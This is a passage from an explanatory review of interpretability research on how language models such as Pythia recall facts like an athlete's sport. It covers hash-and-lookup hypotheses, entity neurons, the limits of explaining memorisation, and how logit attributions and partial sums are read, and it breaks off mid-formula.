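Any constant added to all four values cancels out, so it doesn't matter that most neurons have an average activation far from zero. To estimate the averages, the researchers combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames from their set of athletes. For each athlete, this gave one name with both tokens, about 100 with only the first name, about 100 with only the surname, and about 10,000 with neither.

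A positive excess shows that an AND is present in a neuron's activation, but an earlier layer may have computed it. So the team measured the excess before and after the neuron's non-linear function, which in Pythia is GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. For example, if a neuron's input is Michael + Jordan − 1, its values before the function are 1 for both names, 0 for Michael alone, 0 for Jordan alone and −1 for neither. The excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. ReLU changes the −1 to 0, which raises the excess to 1, so this neuron computes the AND itself. If a neuron only amplifies an existing AND, much of the excess is already there before the function.

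For each athlete, the team kept the neurons whose excess rose across GELU, counting any negative excess before GELU as zero. They multiplied each rise by the neuron's direct effect on L16H20, calculated from the weights, and added up the results. The sum is the part of the AND signal that the neurons themselves compute and pass directly to the head. They divided this sum by the total excess in the probe's score, which also includes ANDs that one layer computes and another passes on.

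If single-step detokenisation were true, this ratio would be close to 100%. The median was about 23%. A median was necessary because some measured excesses were zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless. So for a typical athlete, most of the AND signal that reaches the head comes from neurons whose inputs already contained an AND.

The researchers consider this strong evidence, but they are wary of an experiment that takes a difference of differences of differences. They also made many subjective choices about which neurons to include, though the result seemed robust to these. Another possible problem is that GELU dips slightly below zero for negative inputs, so a neuron could compute an AND by giving a small negative output for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan and about zero for Michael Jordan. The researchers tried to allow for this, but the ratio remained far from 1.

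A low ratio also does not show what the intermediate step is. The ratio would also be low if early neurons computed all the ANDs and later neurons only amplified the resulting sport signal. That would still contradict the single-step hypothesis as stated, but it would depart from it much less than hash and lookup does.

### Combining pieces of words

Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) offers another, weaker argument against a lookup by AND gates. They took words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as one token and gave them to the model in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They measured success by the cosine similarity between the vector at the second piece and the vector for the intact word near the end of the model.

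In pairs of words with the same second piece, copying the attention output of layer 1 from a successful word to a failed one closed 53% of the gap between them. In pairs with the same first piece, copying that attention output closed only 1%, but copying the output of the layer 1 feed-forward layer closed 53%. Attention evidently brings over the first piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the second. Attention and feed-forward layers had the same roles in the athlete experiments, and the two researchers found this pattern in all twelve models they tested. In models that encode each token's position with a learned vector, the process took 5 to 10 layers.

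They then multiplied the layer 1 feed-forward output by a factor between 0 and 4. Similarity rose steadily from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at a factor of 1, then declined. Because there was no step or threshold, Busigin and Pinter conclude that the layer doesn't work by discrete key-value retrieval. This seems too strong, because they scaled the layer's output after its neurons had already fired or not. Even if every neuron were a perfect AND gate, the output vector would still grow smoothly as the factor increased. Scaling the inputs to the neurons would be a better test. Their method also can't be applied to names like Michael Jordan, which have no single-token version for comparison.

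### Neurons for particular people and places

The best evidence for single-neuron lookup comes from a different model. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched seven models for "entity cells", neurons that respond to one particular person, place or organisation. For each of 200 popular entities, they used prompts that mention it in different ways, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each neuron's activation at the last token of the name and ranked the neurons by

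(average activation)² / (standard deviation across prompts)

which favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers.

The top neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2. When the researchers multiplied its activation by −3, a score for how well the model retained facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123. The score for Donald Trump hardly changed. For 131 of the 200 neurons, a test of this kind caused a substantial loss for the matching entity but no general breakdown of the model.

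They also tested whether a neuron could supply an entity that the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over entities, and then activated one entity cell. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, activating the right cell gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time. Activating another entity's cell, or using the average alone, gave a correct answer 1.8% of the time.

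This is hard to reconcile with the idea that single neurons don't matter. It also seems to contradict the Michael Jordan experiment, since one neuron affected several facts about the same entity. But the interventions were very different. Replacing an activation with its average removes a neuron's specific contribution. Multiplying it by −3 removes the contribution and then subtracts three times that amount, which can do damage even if the model would manage well without the neuron. The activation test avoids this problem, but the researchers chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which may somewhat inflate the success rate.

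Entity cells also don't look much like the neurons in single-step detokenisation. The Obama cell remained the top neuron for most misspellings and variants of the name, and results were similarly stable for the acronym "FBI" and for "Paris" in several languages. A neuron that computes an AND on two specific tokens wouldn't respond to all of these. It seems more likely that other components have already mapped the different forms to a similar representation, and the cell then provides access to the information the model has stored about the entity.

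Yona and colleagues found weaker and less consistent causal effects in the other six models, and they tested only popular entities. So some models have single neurons that identify some well-known entities, but this doesn't establish how models identify most names, or how Pythia retrieves a sport.

### The baseball neuron

Pythia has at least one neuron closely tied to a sport. Neuron 6045 in layer 5, which Google DeepMind's team label L5N6045, responds more to baseball players than to other athletes. Used alone to detect baseball players, it has a ROC AUC of 89.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen baseball player activates it more strongly than a randomly chosen other athlete 89.3% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

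The neuron also affects the answer. It directly raises the score for baseball and lowers that for football through L16H20. Replacing its activation with the average increased the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and replacing it with zero increased the loss to 0.559. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer. That is a large effect for one neuron out of 50,000, but the model clearly has other ways to produce the answer "baseball".

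The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal already in the residual stream. Its input and output weights have a cosine similarity of 0.456, whereas two random directions typically have about 0.02. The input weights also overlap with the direction that raises the baseball score through L16H20 (0.22) and with the direction that raises it relative to the other sports (0.184). When the team removed all three directions from the input weights, the ROC AUC dropped only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron must therefore also respond to information about the athletes that isn't yet in the form that L16H20 uses.

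This is roughly what a lookup neuron should look like under the second hypothesis. It fires for many players with one attribute, and it comes after several layers that could have scrambled their names. But it doesn't respond only to baseball. In news text it responded in baseball-like contexts and sometimes to other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post suggested that the response to "goal" makes sense because American football has no goalkeepers, so the word is evidence against a sport that the neuron suppresses. The "External" example may have come from an article about baseball, but the team couldn't easily identify the article.

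### Do the early layers scramble names?

Scrambling should destroy the additive structure of the input. A linear layer f would preserve it, and the outputs for Michael Jordan, Tim Duncan and the two names with swapped surnames would be the corners of a parallelogram. To measure how far a layer departs from this, the researchers took two known athletes, A and B, and swapped their surnames to make two unknown names, C and D. They calculated

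|f(A) + f(B) − f(C) − f(D)| / |f(A) + f(B) − f(C′) − f(D′)|

where C′ and D′ are unrelated unknown names. A result of 0 means that the layer preserves the additive structure completely. A result of 1 means that the swapped names are as far from the originals as arbitrary names are, so the shared tokens no longer count for anything.

Most of the five layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7, and layer 2 scored slightly lower. The residual stream, which still includes the original sum, rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Any non-linear layer breaks the parallelogram to some extent, so the team also repeated the test with the weights and biases shuffled within the layers. Shuffled layers scored only 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests that training has made these layers better at breaking additive structure. Starting from unknown names instead of known athletes made no significant difference,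 as one would expect if the scrambling works on any name.

However, a layer full of neurons that compute ANDs directly from the tokens would also break the parallelogram for the athletes whose facts it stores. The test therefore shows that scrambling in this broad sense happens, but not that later layers depend on it or that early layers do nothing else. More generally, if early layers mix any two features that are present together, interference between features will build up with depth, and a researcher may find a direction for "the word 'the' in a mathematical text" that no later part of the model uses.

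Two other experiments contradict the strong form of the hypothesis. In the first, the team trained a linear probe after each layer to predict an athlete's sport from the residual stream, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with ten random splits because the set of names was small. If the early layers only scrambled names, they would not help the probe classify athletes it hadn't seen, so accuracy would stay flat until the lookup layers and then jump.

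Accuracy instead rose fairly smoothly from about 50% on the summed tokens. The hypothesis allows for a starting point above the 33% expected from guessing, because some athletes' names contain distinctive tokens that already carry information about the sport. But the rise through the supposed scrambling layers shows that those layers add something that players of the same sport have in common. Accuracy also increased significantly between layers 4 and 5, and the baseball neuron only partly explains this increase, so the later layers may specialise in lookup to some degree.

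The early rise, when Pythia's layers start producing the sport, is slightly surprising for another reason. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* points out that if only the middle layers use a feature such as "is in Paris", producing it earlier can interfere with other features in the meantime.

In the second experiment, the researchers combined all the single-token first names and surnames in their data, separated the known athletes from the unknown names, and compared the length of each layer's output vector. The vectors were longer for known names, and a layer that scrambled without any stored knowledge would not distinguish the two groups. Some of the "unknown" names probably belong to real people, but spot checks suggested that this didn't matter much. The difference appeared even in layer 1, which the effective model leaves out. Layer 1 seems to help L16H20 detect whether a name belongs to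 an athlete, which would explain why it responds differently to known names even though it isn't needed to look up the sport.

### An experiment that its authors came to distrust

The remaining possibility is that the early layers mostly scramble names but also add some information about the sport, which the later layers greatly strengthen. Google DeepMind's team call this "partial hash and lookup". The main alternative is that the early layers already work out the sport in some form and the later layers simply amplify it.

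If the baseball neuron performs a lookup, it should use information specific to each player, such as "is George Brett", that can't be recovered from the vectors of other players. If it only amplifies an existing signal, it should depend on something that baseball players share.

To separate these, the researchers took each athlete's vector and removed the part in the space spanned by the other athletes' vectors. With about 1,500 other athletes and 2,560 dimensions, this removed about 60% of the dimensions. They then applied the baseball neuron to what was left. Its ROC AUC was about 60%, much lower than before but significantly above the 50% expected by chance. At first, this seemed to show that the neuron uses information unique to each player.

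The projection doesn't necessarily remove all the shared information. Suppose that every baseball player's vector is the same "baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise, with nothing else that identifies the player. The other players' vectors are noisy copies of that direction. No combination of them cancels the noise completely, so the space they span doesn't quite contain the baseball direction, and some of it remains after the projection. The neuron could detect this remainder and score above 50% even if it did nothing but amplify, so the result is compatible with both explanations.

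### Why the partial version is hard to test

The experiments on Pythia rule out a lookup in which every neuron maps tokens to facts in one step. They also rule out early layers that scramble all names regardless of whether they belong to a known person. The Michael Jordan results are strong evidence against a common set of neurons for all of a person's facts.

Partial hash and lookup has not been ruled out, mainly because it makes no quantitative predictions. It allows the early layers to carry some information about the sport, so neither a gradual rise in probe accuracy nor a longer output for known names can contradict it. The broken parallelogram is consistent with it, but also with other explanations. To be falsifiable, the hypothesis would have to specify how much of the final answer depends on codes for individual names and how much on a sport signal that builds up from layer to layer.

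Measuring those shares would require removing everything that baseball players have in common while leaving the code for each player intact. The researchers tried to do this in the projection experiment, but it failed because they couldn't be sure that they had removed all the common information. The codes are also hard to look for directly, because a good hash resembles random noise. The hypothesis therefore doesn't predict what a code for Michael Jordan should look like, except that it should differ from everyone else's.

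## What intermediate representations does memorisation leave?

Five feed-forward layers in Pythia map an athlete's name to their sport, and nobody has found interpretable steps inside them. In the fourth post of *Fact Finding*, Google DeepMind's team argue that there may be none. If a network can only solve a task by memorising the answers, they see little reason to expect its intermediate values to be interpretable.

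### Memorising and generalising

A task is pure memorisation if seen examples don't help with unseen ones, beyond showing the base rates of the answers. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does little to help work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. If half of the athletes on a list play baseball, guessing "baseball" for a new name will be right about half the time, but the guess is the same for every name.

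In a generalisation task, unlike a memorisation task, rules learned from seen examples help with new ones. The team illustrate the difference with two sets of coloured points. In the first, each point has a random position and is randomly coloured red or blue, so the only way to know its colour is to remember it. In the second, the points form nine clusters in a checkerboard pattern, and a new point probably has the same colour as the rest of its cluster.

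The team distinguish microfeatures, which are properties of one example or a tiny cluster, such as "is Michael Jordan", from macrofeatures, which many examples share, such as "first name is George" or, for the coloured points, "is in the top left cluster". They modelled the terms on statistical physics, where a microstate gives the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, and a macrostate gives only quantities like temperature and pressure. Generalising means treating examples with the same relevant macrofeatures alike. Memorising is necessary when only the microfeatures determine the answer.

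### The argument against circuit-style explanations

With these definitions, the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. In a pure memorisation task, the answers to seen examples give no help with unseen ones beyond base rates.
2. If the input contained a macrofeature that helped to predict the answer, seen examples with that feature would help with unseen examples that share it. A pure memorisation task therefore has no such macrofeature.
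3. A circuit-style explanation breaks a computation into simple steps, and describes what passes between them as features that are relevant to the task.
4. In a network that performs pure memorisation, the intermediate values can only represent macrofeatures that don't predict the answer, or combinations of microfeatures that have no simpler description.

The conclusion is that pure memorisation has no circuit-style explanation, except the trivial one of writing out the whole table of inputs and answers.

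The second premise concerns only features that the network can get from the input. Height would be a good guide to whether someone plays basketball, but a name doesn't contain it. The team also exclude the macrofeature "plays basketball", which is the answer itself, and anything computed from it, such as "plays basketball and is taller than 6'8"", because the network doesn't have these features until it has done the lookup.

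Some of the features that the team call irrelevant are still necessary. "First name is George" is useless for guessing a sport, but the network needs it, together with "surname Brett", to identify the player. The summary of the argument by Nanda and colleagues is clearer on this point. It lists two kinds of meaningful representation that a researcher should expect to find, the original inputs and noisy versions of the answer. Together with the mixtures of microfeatures in the fourth post, this gives three things that can appear between input and output:

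- Input features that the network carries along. The residual stream preserves "first name is George" all the way through the five layers.
- Noisy early versions of the answer. After the first two layers, the stream already favours the right sport, but less reliably than at the end, because it contains only part of the sum that makes up the final output.
- Mixtures of individual examples, such as "3 × is LeBron James + 1 × is Aaron Judge + …". Any neuron fits a description of this kind on a finite list of names, since one can simply write down its activation for each name.

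A noisy answer is meaningful, but it is an unfinished version of the final answer rather than the kind of intermediate step that a circuit-style explanation needs.

Generalising tasks can require intermediate representations that pure memorisation does not. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a question of this kind that it hasn't seen before, a model has to find that Adam's mentor is Drew and then find whom Drew has a crush on, so it must represent Drew somewhere between the question and the answer. A researcher may still fail to find that representation, perhaps because the model stores it in a form that nobody can decode. When the task is pure memorisation, a search can also fail because no intermediate representation exists.

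"Must" is slightly too strong for the simplest generalising tasks, since a single linear layer can apply some rules in one step. A generalising task also doesn't always determine which features a network will use. When Google DeepMind's team trained toy networks on the checkerboard, the networks divided up the space differently depending on settings such as the number of neurons and the random starting weights.

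### What the argument rests on

Nanda and colleagues don't regard their reasoning as fully rigorous. It grew out of experiments with toy networks of one or two feed-forward layers, which they trained to map pairs of integers to fixed random binary labels. They report that these networks were no easier to interpret than Pythia, even though they knew all of the data and could generate as much as they liked. They found neither a small set of important neurons nor meaningful intermediate states.

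The fourth post doesn't describe these experiments. When a reader asked about them, the team said they had run several and left them out because the results were all negative. Without the details, it's hard to judge how strong this evidence is. If the argument is right, a search for meaningful intermediate states will fail, but it would also fail if the networks used some structure the researchers didn't test for.

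Most of the support for the conclusion therefore comes from the team's definitions of pure memorisation and circuit-style explanation, which nearly imply it. It is much less clear that facts in a language model fit the definition of pure memorisation, or that properties of the data are the only intermediate values worth finding.

### Rules of thumb

Many factual tasks are what Google DeepMind's team call memorisation with rules of thumb. Seen examples help to some extent, but perfect performance still requires remembering individual cases. In English, for example, adding "s" makes most nouns plural, but a learner has to memorise "children". The plural of "child" is always "children", so exceptions like this differ from random noise, which a good model should average out.

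One fact can also help predict another. In another of the team's examples, each point has a colour and a shape. Its position doesn't predict either, but nearly all the blue points are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses. A network should memorise both facts more efficiently together than separately. In tasks like these, relevant macrofeatures exist and it makes sense to look for them. The argument then applies only to whatever the rules can't predict.

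Nanda and colleagues chose athletes' sports because the task looked close to pure memorisation. Names do contain some clues, such as a distinctive surname or a cultural origin, but the team thinks these would never give decent accuracy by themselves. A linear probe on the name tokens alone reaches roughly 50% accuracy, which supports their view, although such a probe could miss clues that depend on a combination of tokens.

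A correct answer doesn't show that a model has memorised the fact, either. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) points out that correct completions can come from shallow cues such as overlapping words, associations with a person's name, or a bias in the prompt. How well a set of facts isolates memorisation therefore depends partly on how researchers selected the facts.

Correlated facts may be a more serious complication. Everyone who plays for the Chicago Bulls plays basketball, so a model could look up a player's team and infer the sport from a general rule, which would make "plays for the Bulls" a meaningful intermediate step. The athlete experiments had only one answer per person, but a language model learns many facts about the same people. However, there is no sign that Pythia takes this route for Michael Jordan. Removing single neurons affected the model's recall of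 his sport, team and league in largely unrelated ways, and the effects would probably be more closely related if the model derived one of these facts from another.

### Features for single examples

The idea that memorising networks use features that each represent a single example is older than *Fact Finding*. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) began by asking how a language model can reproduce a text word for word. They thought superposition was a likely answer because, as with names, a separate neuron for each memorised sequence would be wasteful.

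They investigated this in a tiny network that compresses and reconstructs vectors of 10,000 numbers. Each number represents one feature and is zero 99.9% of the time. The network multiplies a vector x by a matrix W, which reduces it to two numbers, and then tries to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Two dimensions can't represent 10,000 features well, and the size of the training set determined what the network represented. With many examples, it represented five features, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, and largely ignored the rest. With few examples, the features had no clear arrangement, but the compressed training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon, one at each. The researchers call these single data point features, in contrast to generalising features. Between the two regimes, more training data made the network worse on new examples before making it better, a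 pattern called double descent.

Henighan and colleagues suggested that memorisation in general might consist of using features of single data points, although they expected this theory to be too simple. Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main results. Jermyn also repeated one example several times in a large training set. With enough repeats, the network kept four generalising features and represented the repeated example in place of the fifth. Some names appear far more often than others in language models' training data, so these models could well contain a similar mixture.

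The boundary between the two kinds of feature is also gradual. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) reported that the confusing behaviour at intermediate sizes was partly caused by poor training. In better-trained networks, memorising gave the lowest training error up to about 500,000 examples, but from about 1,000 examples upwards, the networks increasingly memorised clusters of examples with features in common. Google DeepMind's definition of a microfeature allows for small clusters but doesn't specify how large a cluster must be to count as a macrofeature.

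This toy network only reconstructs its inputs, so it can't show how Pythia stores facts. It does show that a memorising network whose features look meaningless can still look orderly when studied through its training examples.

### Structure that a network invents

The polygon also reveals a gap in the argument, which rules out useful intermediate values that describe the data but not ones that the network creates itself. The polygon's corners are evenly spaced because this keeps the examples apart. The spacing doesn't correspond to any property of the examples, yet a person can understand it.

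The identity codes in the hash and lookup hypothesis would be another case. The codes wouldn't describe the athletes, but "turn the name into a code, then look up the code" would still be an explanation with two distinct steps. Trained networks sometimes learn schemes of this general kind. In *Computation in Superposition*, small networks learned to recognise eight athletes partly by giving first names and surnames arbitrary scores that cancel out for the right pairs.

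Google DeepMind's team accept that other styles of explanation are possible. For example, each neuron might be a weak classifier for the sport, with errors unrelated to those of the other neurons, and the network might add up their outputs. But nobody knows how to search efficiently through such hypotheses, because ruling one out leaves many close variants possible. The team doubt that even a correct hypothesis would be very useful in practice if the intermediate values still meant nothing. They also mention the option of explaining a model's answer by finding the training texts that most influenced it.

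Invented structure may also differ between networks. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 image classifiers from different random starting weights on the same photographs with the same random labels. By the end of training, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on new images they had become more confident and disagreed more. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed much less.

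This fits the idea that pure memorisation leaves each network free to store the answers in its own way, in which case someone who decoded one network might have to start again with the next. But the result concerns only the networks' outputs. All 20 could use the same method, such as hashing, with different random codes, and a researcher who understood that method would learn something about all of them.

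### Facts stored by way of other facts

A reader of the *Fact Finding* posts suggested that language models, like people, might store some facts by connecting them to others. The reader's example was a person learning that "VA==" stands for "T" in base64, a system for writing data as text. The person could memorise this pair directly, or remember it by noticing that VA and T spell VAT, the abbreviation for value added tax.

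"Value added tax" is then a meaningful intermediate step, although it doesn't help to decode any other string. The second premise excludes only features that help across examples, so it doesn't rule out an accidental link like this one. If models memorise in this way, their lookups would contain many meaningful steps but still be hard to interpret, because the step would be different and largely arbitrary for each fact.

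Du and colleagues found a related effect in small transformers after replacing the right answer with a random person in 5% of the training questions. The model could only learn these answers by memorising them, which didn't require working out who Adam's mentor was. But removing the linearly readable information about the mentor from the residual stream, especially at layer 2, made the model substantially worse at giving the memorised answers. The effect was smaller than on questions the model answered by reasoning, but it shows that the memorised answers still partly depended on this intermediate value.

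Du and colleagues also trained a four-layer model on four-digit addition, again with some wrong answers in the training data, and tested which first digit it ranked highest at each layer. On the sums with wrong answers, the top prediction at layer 2 was the correct digit about 50% of the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. At layer 3, it was the correct digit about 0% of the time and the memorised digit about 100% of the time. The model first did some of the addition correctly and then replaced the result with the memorised answer.

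Both models trained mostly on correct answers, so they already had a method for reasoning that memorisation could reuse. A network trained only on random labels would have no such method. In this respect, a language model is more like Du's models, because it learns a great deal that generalises while also memorising facts. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that Pythia's layers contain many representations that serve other tasks. They expect that researchers can ignore those irrelevant to an athlete's sport, but a network's lookup may use a representation that doesn't predict the answer.

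It's less clear whether memorised examples help each other when they have nothing in common. Attri and Guth measured how many times a network had to see each image before it got 95% of the training images right. For a training set of n images, the number was close to

a + b/n

where a and b are constants, so each image needed fewer showings when the set was larger. This was true even when the images consisted of random pixels. For photographs with random labels, the formula gives about 59 showings per image with 3,125 images and about 36 with 50,000. Attri and Guth conclude that the network doesn't learn arbitrary pairs independently.

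A less interesting explanation may be that the network needs a fixed number of showings for each image, plus some to get started. Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of showings, an + b, where b would be the start-up showings, which a larger training set spreads over more images. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, b was about 75,000 whether the labels were true or random and whether the images were photographs or noise. This explanation would predict that, and it doesn't require any image to help with another. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

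### Is "is Michael Jordan" an exception?

Nanda and colleagues' standard example of a microfeature is "is Michael Jordan". Such a feature would be easy to understand and would come between the name and the sport, so it looks like a counterexample to the argument. They think it fairly likely that models have a feature like this for each known person or thing, and suggest that a very large sparse autoencoder might find it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The team doesn't expect many meaningful features for groups of people, apart from rules of thumb such as the origin of a name.

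A commenter on the post called "is Michael Jordan" a macrofeature. Both descriptions can be right, because the distinction depends on the set of examples. Michael Jordan is a single row in a table of athletes, but he appears in many passages of a language model's training text, and recognising him helps predict the next word in all of them. The commenter gave the canary string as a purer case. This is a unique sequence of characters that people put in a document to check whether a model has trained on it. Models can reproduce some of these strings, which have no meaningful parts and no connection to other facts.

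If the model has a feature for Michael Jordan, the lookup has two steps. The tokens of his name activate the feature, which then leads to basketball, Chicago and his other attributes. This would be a better explanation than a single opaque lookup table, and researchers would know where to intervene to affect everything the model has stored about him. But each step would still be a lookup table, because no general rule gets from the tokens to the person or from the person to the sport.

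The entity cells that Yona and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B are the best evidence for such a division. In their test with a placeholder instead of a name, activating one neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and using several raised this only to 42. However, the neuron only had to shift an average over entities towards one of them, not build the whole representation. The researchers describe reliable effects from single neurons as common but not universal, and the nine facts about Michael Jordan gave no sign of such a neuron in Pythia.

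### How layers can build on each other without readable steps

Google DeepMind's team's argument implies that memorisation shouldn't have a meaningful intermediate step. The evidence that Pythia's five layers depend on each other may seem to contradict this, particularly the 23% result, which the team took as evidence of such a step.

"Meaningful" has two senses here. In the experiments, an intermediate value is meaningful if later layers depend on it, while in the argument it is meaningful if it corresponds to a property of the athletes that a person could name. A value can easily be meaningful in only the first sense.

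Suppose layer 2 adds 0.6 to the baseball score for George Brett, who plays baseball, and 0.3 to the baseball score for Tim Duncan, who doesn't, because the two names happen to activate some of the same neurons. A neuron in layer 3 could respond to the vector layer 2 produces for Duncan and subtract 0.4. This neuron depends on layer 2, so cutting the connection would bring the error back. But the pattern it detects is an accident of the weights, and the other names that produce a similar pattern may have nothing in common. Each such correction makes the running total predict the sport more accurately, which fits the gradual rise in probe accuracy from layer to layer.

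## How can partial sums and output contributions be read?

An intermediate vector in the lookup may not correspond to anything a person could name, but a researcher can still measure how much it favours some answers over others. This works because the score for an answer such as "basketball" is a sum, and the amount that one component adds to it is that component's output contribution. Adding the contributions up to a given layer gives a partial sum, and comparing these sums across sports shows which sport has the highest score at that layer.

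### Dividing a score among components

At the last word of the prompt, the residual stream after the final layer is

x = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding of that word and each c is the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer. The model normalises x before it computes the scores. In a common design called RMSNorm, it divides x by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a fixed number. One can move these fixed numbers into the unembedding matrix. If u is the resulting row for "basketball", then

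logit = (u · x) / σ = (u · e) / σ + (u · c₁) / σ + … + (u · cₙ) / σ

Each term after the first is one component's output contribution, and researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) derive it in *The Hydra Effect* on the one condition that σ keeps the value it had in that run. Otherwise the terms are not linear in the components' outputs, because σ depends on the whole of x.

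The same algebra works for smaller parts. A feed-forward layer's output is h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, so neuron i contributes hᵢ(u · vᵢ)/σ. A head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so we can attribute part of its contribution to "Jordan" and part to "sport".

A single logit means little, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers therefore subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or take the difference between the logits of two answers. The choice affects which components look important. A head that adds 2 to the logit of every sport raises "basketball" well above the average word, but doesn't change the difference between "basketball" and "baseball". The *Fact Finding* experiments compared one sport with another, so they could not detect components that only establish that the answer is a sport.

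The neurons that look up the sport need one more step. They act at the "Jordan" position, so their direct contribution to the score at "of" is zero. But if the attention weight α of head L16H20 stays fixed, neuron i at the name contributes

hᵢ · α · (u · W_OV vᵢ)

through that head, apart from the normalising factors. This leaves out whatever the neuron does by changing the activations of later neurons. In Pythia that is a large omission, because the five lookup layers build on each other's outputs. Contributions identify the neurons that wrote the answer, and these may not be the ones that worked it out.

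### When the normalising factor moves

Holding σ fixed is harmless when describing a single run, but it is an approximation when the contribution is used to predict what would happen without the component, because removing the component also changes σ.

Suppose the logit is 10 and one head contributes 0.5. Removing the head leaves a sum of 9.5. If σ also shrinks enough to increase the remaining contributions by 2%, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so it falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, explain why σ tends to shrink. The output of a head that strongly supports the next word usually points in a similar direction to much of the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. For one head in Pythia 160M, this happened on about 91% of the tokens where the head contributed most.

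Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. On 1,000 passages, they compared each head's attributed contribution with the change in the correct word's score when they subtracted the head's output and normalised again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average effect. When they fine-tuned the model to work with a constant in place of σ, the discrepancy fell to zero, as the algebra requires, and the model's predictions became slightly worse. The 49% is an average over all heads on ordinary text, so the error may be quite different for the few heads that contribute most to a factual answer.

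Some components act almost entirely through σ. The "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium's last layer have large output weights but change all the scores by about the same amount, so direct logit attribution makes them look irrelevant. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without normalisation.

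### Every neuron as a lookup table

When the list of names is finite, the whole network can be read exactly as a sum of lookup tables, one per neuron. Each table lists that neuron's contribution to the output for every athlete. Google DeepMind's team describe training as solving a constraint satisfaction problem, in which the tables must add up to a high score for the right class and a low one for the wrong class.

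A made-up example with three neurons and four players shows how this can work. Each number is a contribution to the basketball score minus the baseball score, so it should be positive for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan and negative for George Brett and Babe Ruth. The numbers are relative to each neuron's average over a larger set of athletes. (Without this subtraction, a ReLU neuron could not have entries of both signs, because its activation is never negative.)

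| | Jordan | Duncan | Brett | Ruth | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Neuron 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | 2 of 4 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 of 4 |

No single neuron does better than chance, but the partial sums are right for two players, then three, then all four. After two neurons, the only accurate description of what the network detects is "plays basketball or is Babe Ruth". There is no reason to look for that as a concept, because it is an estimate of the answer that still contains one mistake.

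With only four names, some label will nearly always fit an individual neuron. Neuron 1 is positive for Jordan and Ruth, arguably the most famous of the four, so it could be called a fame detector, but fame doesn't separate basketball players from baseball players. The partial sums also depend on the order of addition. Neurons 2 and 3 together give (0, 2, 0, −2), which is zero for both Jordan and Brett. In a real model the order of the layers is fixed, but the neurons within a layer all add their outputs at once.

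The table reading is exact but not much help. Accounting for 1,500 facts in the effective model in Pythia would take about 50,000 tables with 1,500 entries each, or 75 million numbers. The table reading also applies to any network on any finite set of inputs, including networks that generalise. Google DeepMind's example is a neuron in an image classifier that responds to a vertical edge on the left. One could list its activation for every image in a dataset, but "vertical edge on the left" is shorter and also predicts its activation on new images. For pure memorisation, the argument about macrofeatures implies that no shorter description of this kind exists.

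### Why weak votes are enough

Adding more neurons can make the total reliable even if every neuron is barely better than chance. Suppose that each of N neurons casts a vote whose average is m in favour of the right answer and whose standard deviation is s. If the votes are independent, their sum has an average of Nm and a standard deviation of √N · s. The average grows faster than the spread, and with approximately normal totals the sum favours the right answer with probability

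Φ(√N · m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m/s = 0.05, one neuron is right about 52% of the time. A hundred neurons are right 69% of the time, and 1,000 about 94%. Someone who inspected any one of the thousand would see almost nothing related to the sport.

This resembles bagging, a statistical method that trains many classifiers on random resamples of the same data and combines their votes. Google DeepMind's team had bagging in mind when they suggested that neurons might be weak classifiers, but nobody has confirmed this in a language model. McGrath and colleagues mention earlier work in which image classifiers with residual connections behaved like ensembles of shallower networks, but that work concerned whole paths through the layers, not single neurons, and did not involve factual recall.

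The formula is also very sensitive to the assumption of independence. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, the probability becomes

Φ(√N · (m/s) / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ))

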